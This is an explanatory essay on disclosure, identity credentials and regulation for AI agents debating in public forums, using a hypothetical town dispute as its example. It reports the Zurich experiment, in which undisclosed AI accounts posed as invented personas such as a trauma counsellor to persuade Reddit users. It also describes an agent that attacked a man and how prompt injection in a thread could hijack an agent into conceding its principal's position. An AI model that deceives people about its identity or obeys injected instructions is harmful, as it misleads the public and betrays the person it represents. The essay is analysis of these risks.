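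The comparison with humans somewhat overstates the models' ability, since it sets the best of sixteen drafts against every top-level comment that people posted. But in the summary, the personalised comments also rank above about 99 percent of the forum's frequent commenters, so the models were probably very persuasive. How persuasive they were is less certain, because the team dropped posts that had since been deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If persuaded posters were less likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high.

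The experiment also can't show how much concealment contributed to the results, because none of the accounts disclosed that they used AI. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. That may be true of the study they wanted to run, but it doesn't settle whether labelled comments would have earned as many deltas.

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in March and made it public on April 26, 2025. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the moderators pointed out that the forum bans bots and requires people to disclose AI-written comments. They also objected to the characters the accounts had played. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in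 abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication.

The university's ethics commission replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to block the paper, saying that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based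 study* reports that they apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns about AI authorship. Reddit's systems seem to have been better than its users at detecting the accounts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though the order of events is unclear.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, had a language model code all 1,532 archived comments. The model classified 42.9 percent as claiming an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 74.8 percent as appealing to outside sources such as laws or research. A label saying that an AI wrote the comments would have exposed the identity claims as false, but it would not have shown readers which citations were misleading. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure is not enough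 and call for independent audits of how AI systems build credibility.

Disclosing the instructions would have told readers more than the label "AI-generated". Willison quotes a prompt that the team planned to use, which forbade lying about facts but added that the model was "allowed to make up a persona". Readers who saw only the label might suppose that the story belonged to a real person behind the account, but the prompt would show them that it was invented. The profiling prompt, which 404 Media reproduces, stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent. If it had been disclosed, anyone on the forum could have pointed out that this was false.

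### Does a label make people harder to persuade?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the simplest label. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and showed the rest no author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

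Overall, the label made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, but neither difference was significant. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the result. But older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

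Earlier studies were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A reader can call an argument unconvincing because a machine wrote it and still shift her view after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues asked for people's views before and after reading, which is closer to what matters in a town about to make a decision.

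Their result suggests that a label won't protect residents, and that it won't ruin Ana's case, as she may fear. But it covers a narrow kind of disclosure. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and it didn't reveal that the researchers had prompted the model to persuade. Nobody in the experiment read a label like "AI agent, instructed by a shop owner to oppose the lane", which would give a reader much better grounds for discounting the message.

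The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers chose issues on which few people held firm views. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to reduce a message's persuasiveness more if the message sounds personal. Many of the Zurich comments sounded personal, so a label might have made them less persuasive, even though it didn't change how persuasive a paragraph about student athletes was.

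### Trust, cooperation and the right to know

A label can change how much people trust a speaker without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the participants advised by a language model all knew what it was, and they rated it more trustworthy and more convincing than other participants rated human advisers. But the amounts they donated did not differ from those of people with human advisers or no adviser. Human advice had no detectable effect either, so this is a weak test of influence, but it does show that readers' ratings of an agent are a poor guide to whether it affects them.

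The strongest argument for concealment is that people may cooperate more with a bot when they don't know it is one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play this game with bots or other people, and sometimes misinformed them about which. Bots that passed as human were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared once people knew they faced a bot.

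Later experiments had mixed results on how much disclosure reduces cooperation. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study of 3,552 people who showed less trust, fairness and cooperation in several economic games when they knew the other player was a language model. But *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that when players could exchange messages, people cooperated with a known AI no less than with a human. Their most common strategy against a human was tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, while against the AI it was to cooperate every time.

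The second experiment is closer to the high street example because agents on a forum always communicate. It also suggests that people may care more about knowing how an agent will behave than about how well it chats. For automated negotiation, the paper recommends being open about the agent's strategy. When Ben's agent offers to support a safer junction, Ana will be more willing to deal with it if she knows whether it has the authority to keep the bargain.

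Even if concealment did produce more cooperation or kinder threads, residents would still have a claim to know what they are talking to. A neighbour who spends an hour answering Ana's agent in the hope of changing a voter's mind has wasted that hour, whether or not the agent's post changed her own opinion. People on r/changemyview wrote sympathetic replies to strangers whose suffering a model may have made up. Measuring persuasion would miss both harms. An average gain in cooperation wouldn't account for them either, because the people who gained never had the chance to refuse.

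Concealment also affects people outside the conversation. After the Zurich experiment, the Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. An undetected agent may make its own thread go better, which benefits its operator, while giving everyone on the forum a reason to doubt every other thread.

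### The case against naming everything

None of this shows that Ana must publish her name. People have good reasons to argue anonymously, particularly in a small town. Ben may lose customers if cyclists learn he opposes the lane, and a tenant might not want to contradict her landlord. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with a woman Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax. The court saw anonymity as a way to protect unpopular speakers from retaliation.

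An agent makes it riskier for its principal to be named, because people may also blame the principal for words the principal never approved. If Ben's agent insults a customer under the label "posting for Ben", people will blame Ben. But an anonymous principal can send out a reckless agent without facing personal consequences, as Shambaugh discovered when he had to appeal to an operator he couldn't identify.

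The Zurich case shows a middle option between the two. The moderators knew who the researchers were but withheld their names for privacy, as did the university. The public still learned which institution was responsible, and the moderators knew where to send a complaint. A forum could similarly keep Ana's identity on file and show readers only "a resident of the high street area", with the same pseudonym on everything her agent posts. Readers would know less about her motives, but they would still know her agent's assigned side and any other accounts she controls, which matter most for weighing its posts.

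The case for this compromise is weaker for organisations. If a parking firm pays for an agent, residents learn far more from the firm's name than they would from an individual's, and the firm has less to fear from angry neighbours. Describing it only as "a local business" would mislead residents.

Naming a principal can also prejudice readers, including language models, against a good argument. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements, and changed only the stated author. Crediting a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.18 percent overall and 24.43 percent on international politics. Its agreement with one statement on Taiwan was 85 percent when the stated author was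 "a person" and 0 percent for "a person from China".

These models are old, and results about Taiwan may not apply to a debate about a cycle lane. But if residents rely on AI summaries, a principal's name or nationality could cause an argument to be given less weight without residents knowing. Software that summarises the thread should therefore work from text without names. It could still report afterwards which side each argument came from.

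Publishing all of an agent's instructions could expose private information, as publishing complete logs would. It could also reveal that Ana would settle for a lane that stops short of the bakery, and the other side would then have no reason to offer her more. Residents need to know that her agent must support the lane, whether it may invent a persona and whether any subject is off limits, but not what she would accept.

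A label on each of an agent's posts could read, "AI agent for a local resident, instructed to support the lane. No other agent here acts for the same resident." The names of the operator and the model could go on a linked page, since fewer readers will use them. The wording should avoid "expert" and similar praise.

### What a label does to other agents

Ben's agent will also read the label before replying. Several experiments suggest that models act differently when the other party appears to be an AI, although none involved a public argument.

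Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. Kim told 28 models that they were playing either humans or AIs. Of these, 21 clearly changed their guess depending on the opponent, typically choosing 20 against humans and 0 against AIs.

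Kim regards this as a form of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models expect AIs to reason further than people do. That expectation could be useful in a debate, for example if Ben's agent skips the basics when it knows it is answering another agent. But the residents reading along may need those basics.

Knowing that a counterpart is human can also make agents fairer. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but not when the researchers described it as human. If the same happens in arguments, other agents will treat an honestly labelled agent worse than one that passes for a person, which gives dishonest operators another reason to leave the label off.

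Disclosing which model an agent runs on may change how other agents treat it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which each could contribute up to 10 points per round to a common pool. Some models were told that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. In the first study, this difference in what models were told changed average contributions by as much as 4.2 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. After the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons, the largest change was 1.3 points. The effect evidently depends a good deal on phrasing, so it is too early to say whether two agents from the same company would go easy on each other if they knew of the connection.

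The clearest result on debate concerns a more basic label. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, looked at what an agent does after disagreeing with a peer. Conformity is how often it switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. In their model, the gap between the two is

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / B

where b is the agent's existing belief in each answer, w is the extra weight that an answer gets because of who gave it, and B is the agent's total belief across all answers. Between copies of one model, the differences in belief should average out to zero. Any gap that remains must then come from w.

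Choi and colleagues gave one Qwen model a general-knowledge test. When ordinary prompts labeled each answer as the agent's own or a peer's, the gap was 0.608, a strong tendency to defer. When they removed the labels, it fell to 0.024. The agent saw the same answers both times, so almost all of its deference had come from the labels.

A forum could show names and labels to people but give agents an unlabelled version of a factual dispute. Ana's agent would then judge the claim that two shops lost trade without knowing who made it. The agent would still need to know which messages come from Ana, or anybody in the thread could give it orders. The method is also less useful in a two-sided quarrel, because an agent can usually work out who wrote a post from the side the post takes.

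## How could an agent prove who it is and for whom it speaks?

A label that anyone can type or leave out doesn't prove whether a person or an agent wrote a post, or whose agent it was. Somebody who wants to embarrass Ana can open an account under her agent's name and abuse the bakery's customers, and residents can't tell from the thread that the account is fake. On Moltbook, even researchers with a large record of posts have struggled to tell which ones came from people.

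### What the timing of posts reveals

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to find out whether people had prompted these posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would disturb the rhythm. The measure was the coefficient of variation,

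CoV = s / m

where m is the average gap between an account's posts and s is the standard deviation of those gaps. An agent that posts like clockwork scores 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this standard and 54.8 percent were human-influenced.

Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each. The accounts behind the consciousness claims, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion scored above 1. The account that posted the first anti-human manifesto scored 0.88, and the other two had no usable score. Li concluded that people were behind most of the famous posts.

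That may well be true, since owners can dictate posts word for word, but the timing evidence is weak. Only 15.3% of accounts counted as autonomous, so four chosen at random would include none of them about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). An agent also doesn't have to post at every heartbeat. If it posts at a random half of them, its timing score will be √0.5, or about 0.71, even without human intervention.

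Li's main check on the method has a similar problem. A security breach took Moltbook offline, and the restart reset every agent's login. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent were human-influenced, which Li took as confirmation that agents with attentive owners came back first. But the outage itself makes posting times irregular. It lasted about 68 hours according to the paper's timestamps, although the text gives 44. An agent that posted every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, would score nearly 2 if the calculation counted the outage as a gap.

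Timing is better at exposing accounts that one operator runs together. Four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of the comments in Li's initial collection. On the 877 posts where two or more of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their wording was more varied than ordinary commenters', so a moderator looking for repeated text would have missed them. The pattern disappeared after February 5, and new accounts appeared with different timing. A forum that relies on such clues has to keep finding new ones. Requiring credentials would put the burden of proof on the speaker instead.

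### Whom should a credential identify?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity links everything an AI does to a responsible human, much as banking rules link transactions to identifiable people. Thick identity separates one agent from another over time, with each agent defined as a lasting unit with coherent goals.

If Ana's agent posts a made-up figure, thin identity lets others trace the post to Ana. Thick identity would show whether the agent posting on Thursday is the same one that posted on Monday. Between those days, the developer may have updated the agent's model, and Ana may have rewritten its character file or started a second copy with the same memory. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents can also work in swarms, combine models from different companies and exist only for a single task. Outsiders can't tell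 whether it is the same agent by inspecting the model, because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

They still consider thick identity essential, because principals can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. If the law could punish only the shop for a shop assistant's violent rampage, the assistant would have no legal reason to refrain. They therefore want the law to be able to penalize AI agents directly. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. They argue that the AIs in charge would guard the certificate because they need the company's money and computing power to reach their goals.

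This may suit agents that run businesses for years, but it fits Ana's agent poorly, since the agent may not remember on Tuesday what it conceded on Monday. If her agent lies, the forum needs only thin identity to suspend Ana's right to post through any agent, however many copies she runs. The forum would need a thicker identity only to keep a record of an agent's accuracy. If the company behind Ben's agent switches to another model, the old model's good record is weak evidence that the new one will be accurate, so the forum could show the date of the switch beside the record.

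### How a credential works

Digital credentials use pairs of keys. A program signs a text with its private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the text is unchanged, but can't produce such a signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an issuer that signs claims, a holder that presents them and a verifier that checks them. In the high street example, the issuer could be the town library, the holder Ana's agent and the verifier the forum.

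1. Ana shows the library her card, and her agent sends the library its public key. The library signs a statement that whoever holds the matching private key may post and reply in the high street thread, for one registered resident, until Friday.
2. The agent writes a post and signs the text together with the thread's address and the time, so that nobody can reuse the post elsewhere.
3. The forum checks the library's signature on the statement and the agent's signature on the post.
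4. The forum checks that the statement is still valid and that it permits posting in this thread. It then publishes the post.

An impostor who copied the agent's name could not sign as the agent, so a forum that rejects unsigned posts would have stopped the abuse in Ana's name. But the signature doesn't prove that software wrote the post. The private key is on Ana's laptop, so she could sign an insult she typed herself, though she would still be answerable for it.

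*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for such a statement. It extends OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. The table shows how the main fields might look for Ana's agent.

| Field | Status in the proposal | Entry for Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| agent_provider | Required | Resident 4821, who hosts it herself |
| agent_model | Required | The name of its language model |
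| agent_instance_id | Required | The copy that started on Tuesday evening |
| delegator_sub | Required | Resident 4821 |
| delegation_purpose | Recommended | Argue for the cycle lane |
| delegation_constraints | Optional | Five replies, ending on Friday |
| delegation_chain | Optional | Resident 4821 allows this agent to post and reply |

The purpose field could carry the agent's assigned side, which residents most need to know. The rules for naming the principal are weaker, because the required delegator field names whoever delegated authority most recently. For Ben's agent, that may be the software company, so every required entry could be true without mentioning Ben. A forum that wants to know whether seven agents speak for seven shopkeepers would have to require the delegation chain, which OIDC-A leaves optional.

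Each step in the chain records who gave permission, who received it, when, and for what. The forum checks that it trusts whoever certified each step, that the steps connect in order, and that no step grants more permission than the one before it. Suppose Ben allows the company to post and reply, the company passes this permission to its agent, and the agent lets a helper read the thread to look for unanswered points. The forum would refuse a post from the helper, but it can't tell whether the helper wrote the text that the agent posted. The proposal also doesn't require a signature on each step, and without those signatures the forum has to trust the last issuer's account of the whole chain.

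An OIDC-A token identifies an agent when it logs in but doesn't sign each post. The forum would still need the message signature in step 2 to let people elsewhere check a copied post.

### Proving one person without a name

The name "Resident 4821" hides Ana's identity, but nothing so far stops her from also being Resident 4822. To prevent this, *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each person at most one credential. People could use it on different sites without the sites or the issuer being able to link their activity.

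One way to build this is to put a secret number, s, in Ana's credential, which the issuer signs without seeing it. For a forum F, her software calculates

pseudonym = h(s, F)

where h always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to s. Her software then sends a zero-knowledge proof. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that such a proof can show that somebody holds a valid credential without revealing the data in it. Here it would show that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer signed. If Ana registers ten agents on the town forum, all ten get the same pseudonym, and the forum can count them as one voice. On another forum she gets a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't connect her posts by comparing names.

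This would make the false shopkeepers harder to create without ruling them out. The company behind Ben's agent could pay six residents to lend their credentials, though any of them might reveal the arrangement. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to get a pseudonym from each. Organisations such as a parking firm would need another kind of credential, because this one is for individual people. A pseudonym also offers limited protection in a small town, where neighbours may recognise Ana by her interest in the school junction.

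Personhood credentials also conflict with thin identity. Arbel and colleagues want every act to be traceable to a human who can answer for it, but Adler and colleagues designed their credential to prevent such tracing. If Ana's agent libels Ben, he can't find out whom to sue. The forum can still suspend the pseudonym, and the suspension would last because Ana can't easily get another. That is probably enough for a minor dispute, such as one about parking. For serious accusations, the issuer could keep a sealed record of who holds each pseudonym and open it only on a court's order, but Ana would have to trust the issuer to keep it sealed.

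### What engineers have proposed

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each running instance of an AI system have an identifier. People dealing with the system could use it to look up information such as safety certificates or whom to contact if something goes wrong. This would have helped Shambaugh, who had no way to contact the operator of the agent that attacked him. But the proposal is a framework rather than a finished format, and its most detailed version relies on the companies that deploy AI systems, whereas Ana deploys her own.

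Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have drafted a way for bots to sign each request they send to a website. The bot also points to a web address that lists its public key. The town forum could use that key to confirm that a request came from the company behind Ben's agent, and block impostors using the company's name. The signature would not show which customer the agent was speaking for.

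Decentralised identifiers suit Ana better. Her agent would generate its own identifier from a key pair, without asking a company or government for one. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration is a poor fit for agents that people can copy or retire at machine speed. But anyone can generate as many of these identifiers as they like, and the researchers assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid ones at negligible cost. The identifiers are mainly useful for showing that two posts came from holders of the same key.

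Ramil and colleagues strengthen the identifier by adding a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its behaviour and a link to a responsible human. They designed the scheme for agents that trade and move money. A forum could use the link to a human, but the other two would be harder to use. If Ana uses a commercial model, she can't fingerprint weights that the developer keeps secret. Her agent's behaviour should also change when she changes her instructions, so a sudden change wouldn't show that somebody had tampered with it.

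Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and found only one ready to use for agents. They rated five others "partial", including OAuth 2.0, the most common way for one program to get permission to use another on a person's behalf. The one that was ready issues short-lived credentials to running programs, so that one server can confirm which program on another server is contacting it. A forum could use these credentials to identify the program connecting to it, but not the person or organization it speaks for.

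Chains of delegation were the largest gap. OAuth handles a single step well, such as Ana authorising her agent. But when her agent authorises a second agent, which then authorises a third, no deployed protocol could prove which human had authorised the final act. Otsuka and colleagues also found that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions, so software can't reliably tell whether a delegation has widened them. One IETF draft proposed credentials that identify both the agent and its owner, but its security considerations section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

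Work on identifying agents was still in progress in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the topic came up repeatedly at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. One session covered tracing delegation and interactions, in an informal format that the IETF often uses to gauge interest before starting a working group.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents used by companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a NIST project on how to identify agents, grant them permissions, link them to users and log what they do. Its examples are agents that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software inside an organisation. In the town forum, every agent is external, including Ana's.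 The project leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources" at first, though later stages could cover public-facing agents and those of individuals.

Starting with companies is reasonable, because a company can issue credentials to its own agents and control the systems they use. Even companies don't do this routinely. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The agency has since published two blog posts, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE's undated project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists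 a draft project description as a future step. A town that wants to check agents' identities soon can't wait for a finished standard for public forums.

### Surveillance and exclusion

Identifying an agent can expose its principal. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what that means for the people they act for. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that identity fields could let different sites track the same agent, and that delegation chains reveal relationships between agents and their users. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide what a credential contains, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the proofs don't hide who checks it or when. If the forum contacted the library at every heartbeat, the library could collect 48 records a day of when Ana's agent visited the thread.

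The forum can avoid this by storing the library's public key and downloading a list of cancelled credentials once a day, so that it could check signatures without contacting the library each time. But a stolen credential might keep working for up to a day after Ana reports it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a wider conflict between investigators' need to link events and privacy, which depends on keeping those events unlinked, and found no framework that achieves both. The town forum can favour privacy in its login records, since the posts are already public.

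Strict requirements could also exclude agents like Ana's. The company behind Ben's agent can afford staff to manage credentials, but Ana has only a laptop. Otsuka and colleagues argue that systems which block every agent without approved credentials select for resources rather than trustworthiness, and that the excluded agents carry on through unofficial channels. Ana, for example, might copy her agent's text into her personal account, where it would appear to come from a human instead of an openly labelled agent.

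The forum could avoid this by issuing agent credentials itself. Ana would log in to her ordinary account, register her agent's public key, choose the agent's permissions and get a button to cancel them. This would need no new standard, and an agent running on a laptop would qualify as easily as one on a company's server. The credential would work on only one forum and would prove no more about Ana than her account already does. She would still need the library's statement or a personhood credential to show that she has only one account.

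### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

According to Li, the breach that closed Moltbook exposed about 1.5 million API keys, which work like passwords for programs. The forum stores the same secret the agent sends, so anyone who copies the database can pose as any agent in it. With signatures, the forum would store only public keys, which are useless to an impostor. Nagabhushanaradhya advises against shared secrets for agents for a similar reason.

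A thief could still take the private key from Ana's laptop, or steal a token, the temporary pass a site issues after a login. Some newer tokens work only with a private key, so a stolen copy is useless alone. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Short expiry dates also limit the damage, and would barely inconvenience Ana if her agent needs permission only until Friday.

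An attacker may not need to steal an agent's credentials if they can hijack the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. Otsuka and colleagues note that a hijacked agent's credentials stay valid because the key and the software haven't changed. This is a particular danger in a debate, since Ana's agent has to read whatever its opponents write. If a hostile post got it to stop supporting the cycle lane, the concession would carry a genuine signature, which would give residents more reason to believe that it came from Ana.

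Signatures can help here if Ana signs her instructions too. Her agent's software could then refuse any change of position that lacks her signature, however official a message in the thread looks. The software has to enforce the check, because messages can lead a model to ignore a rule about signatures that is only in its prompt. For major concessions, the forum could also require a signature made with a key that only Ana holds, perhaps on her phone.

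### A genuine signature on a false claim

An agent can pass every identity check and still make up a figure. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, and not the model, the instructions or the intent behind the next action. Even special hardware can prove only which program is running, not that the program is honest. Ben's agent could be the software the company says it is, act within its permissions, and still mislead the town about shop closures.

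A "verified" badge may do harm if residents read it as a judgment on the post. The forum could instead state only what it has checked, such as "Posts for one registered resident." Verifying identity helps with honesty indirectly, by making a bad record harder to escape. If residents find that three of an agent's last ten citations were wrong, the forum can show this beside its next post. Where each principal can get only one credential, opening a new account won't erase that record.

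## What do forums and laws require, and do agents comply?

Even if Ana's agent can prove that it posts for one registered resident, the town forum still has to decide whether to allow agents at all. It could admit only people, admit labeled agents, or judge posts only by their content, regardless of who wrote them.

### Who may post

The guidelines of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, prohibit comments that AI has generated or edited, because the site is for conversation between humans. English Wikipedia is nearly as strict. It requires approval for each task a bot performs, and editors may strike out or collapse discussion comments that a language model evidently wrote. Since March 2026 it has also barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, apart from limited copyediting and translation.

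The best argument for excluding agents is that people come to a forum to talk to each other. A resident who tells a neighbour why the school junction frightens her hopes the neighbour will remember it, and an agent may not. An agent can also write a long reply in seconds, while a volunteer moderator with little time to spare needs several minutes to read it and check its sources. Finally, a forum that admits only people doesn't need to check whom an agent speaks for.

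Bans on AI writing burden some people who have something to say. Ana has little time to write her own posts, and a neighbour who writes poor English may rely on AI to correct his comments, which Hacker News forbids. Bans also work best on honest people. The Zurich researchers' disguised accounts posted for months in a Reddit community that banned bots, so a ban may remove only the labelled agents. Matplotlib's rule is easier to enforce because it requires a human who understands the code, and a maintainer can ask that person to explain it.

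X and Reddit allow openly automated accounts. X offers a label that links such an account to the one that manages it, and its automation rules require written approval for bots that reply using AI. In 2026, Reddit began labelling accounts that use automation in permitted ways and asking suspicious accounts to show that a person runs them.

If Ana's agent is labeled, she can take part and residents can discount the agent's enthusiasm. A forum also needs to know which accounts are agents before it can set separate limits, such as five replies for agents and no limit for people. Dishonest operators can still leave the label off, and the evidence on whether labels change readers' minds is mixed.

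The third policy is to judge content alone. Moderators remove posts that are abusive, repetitive or false, and don't have to guess who wrote them. A council survey shows the same shop takings whether Ana, her agent or a parking firm links to it. Nobody gains by hiding an agent's involvement, and a good argument is judged fairly even if its author is unpopular. Reddit's site-wide rules are close to this policy because they don't prohibit AI-written posts in general, though individual communities may.

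Judging posts on their merits, regardless of author, works well for the survey but badly for testimony. "I nearly hit a child at that junction" is useful only if a person wrote it about something that happened. The author also matters when residents want to know how many shopkeepers oppose the lane. Judging each post takes time, so a forum that ignores authorship still needs a limit on volume. The town could combine the policies by letting anyone, including an agent, add a source to the list of evidence while reserving a separate thread for residents' own experiences.

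Moltbook reverses the usual rule by admitting agents and asking humans to watch. It also restricts content, for example by banning cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and limits how much new agents may do.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the town were in the EU, the company behind Ben's agent would be a provider. Ben would probably be a deployer, even though he has no technical control over the agent, because he decides what it is for.

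A provider must design its system so that people who interact with it directly know that it is AI no later than their first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. A provider often can't predict where its agent will post. In that case, it must build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. This duty applies even if the provider doesn't run the forum.

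The guidelines also state that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". This goes beyond Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide that the law doesn't require an agent to name its principal. The paragraph on agents leaves open whether describing the principal as "a local resident" would be enough. That matters to Ana, who may have good reasons not to give her name.

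It is less clear whether the duty covers bystanders, because it depends on interaction. The European Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange, which the AI system can start. A resident who replies to Ben's agent is therefore covered. A resident who only reads could have replied, so labelling every post is the safe way to comply. Moltbook is harder to classify. The guidelines exempt background exchanges between machines if the output is not meant to reach people, but anyone can read Moltbook. However, its human visitors aren't supposed to reply, and the law requires no notice when it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI.

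Ana's position is uncertain too. The exemption for purely personal use removes a deployer's duties but not a provider's, and her agent runs on OpenClaw, which is free software. Free and open-source AI systems still fall under Article 50, but free components that are not themselves AI systems do not. One could argue that OpenClaw is only a component because it needs a separate language model. It is then unclear who the provider of the agent Ana put together on her laptop would be. The guidelines' examples of providers are companies and other organisations, so they do little to clarify her case.

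Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists politics, public administration and environmental protection among these matters, so a cycle lane should qualify. Ana doesn't have to label her agent's posts under this rule if her campaigning is purely personal. Ben is defending his bakery's trade, which looks more like a business activity, so the same paragraph might need a label only when his agent posts it. When Ben's agent cites a survey, it is informing the public as well as arguing, although Ben might say it is only arguing.

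Ben could avoid the label by having somebody review the post and take editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, so correcting the spelling would not be enough. If a person properly reviews the agent's text and posts it themselves, the provider's duty to disclose the AI doesn't apply either.

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to comply. Such a mark may help the forum's software find AI posts, but a resident reading the thread won't see it.

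A forum that only hosts what others post has no duty under Article 50. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but platforms aren't liable under the Act if they don't. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. An authority can find a software company much more easily than it can find the anonymous owner of one agent.

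Article 50 doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of an experiment on whether people can tell AI from humans. A team repeating the Zurich experiment could try to rely on this exemption, but research ethics, data protection law and the forum's own rules would still apply.

### California's narrower laws

California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019, holds whoever uses the bot responsible. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

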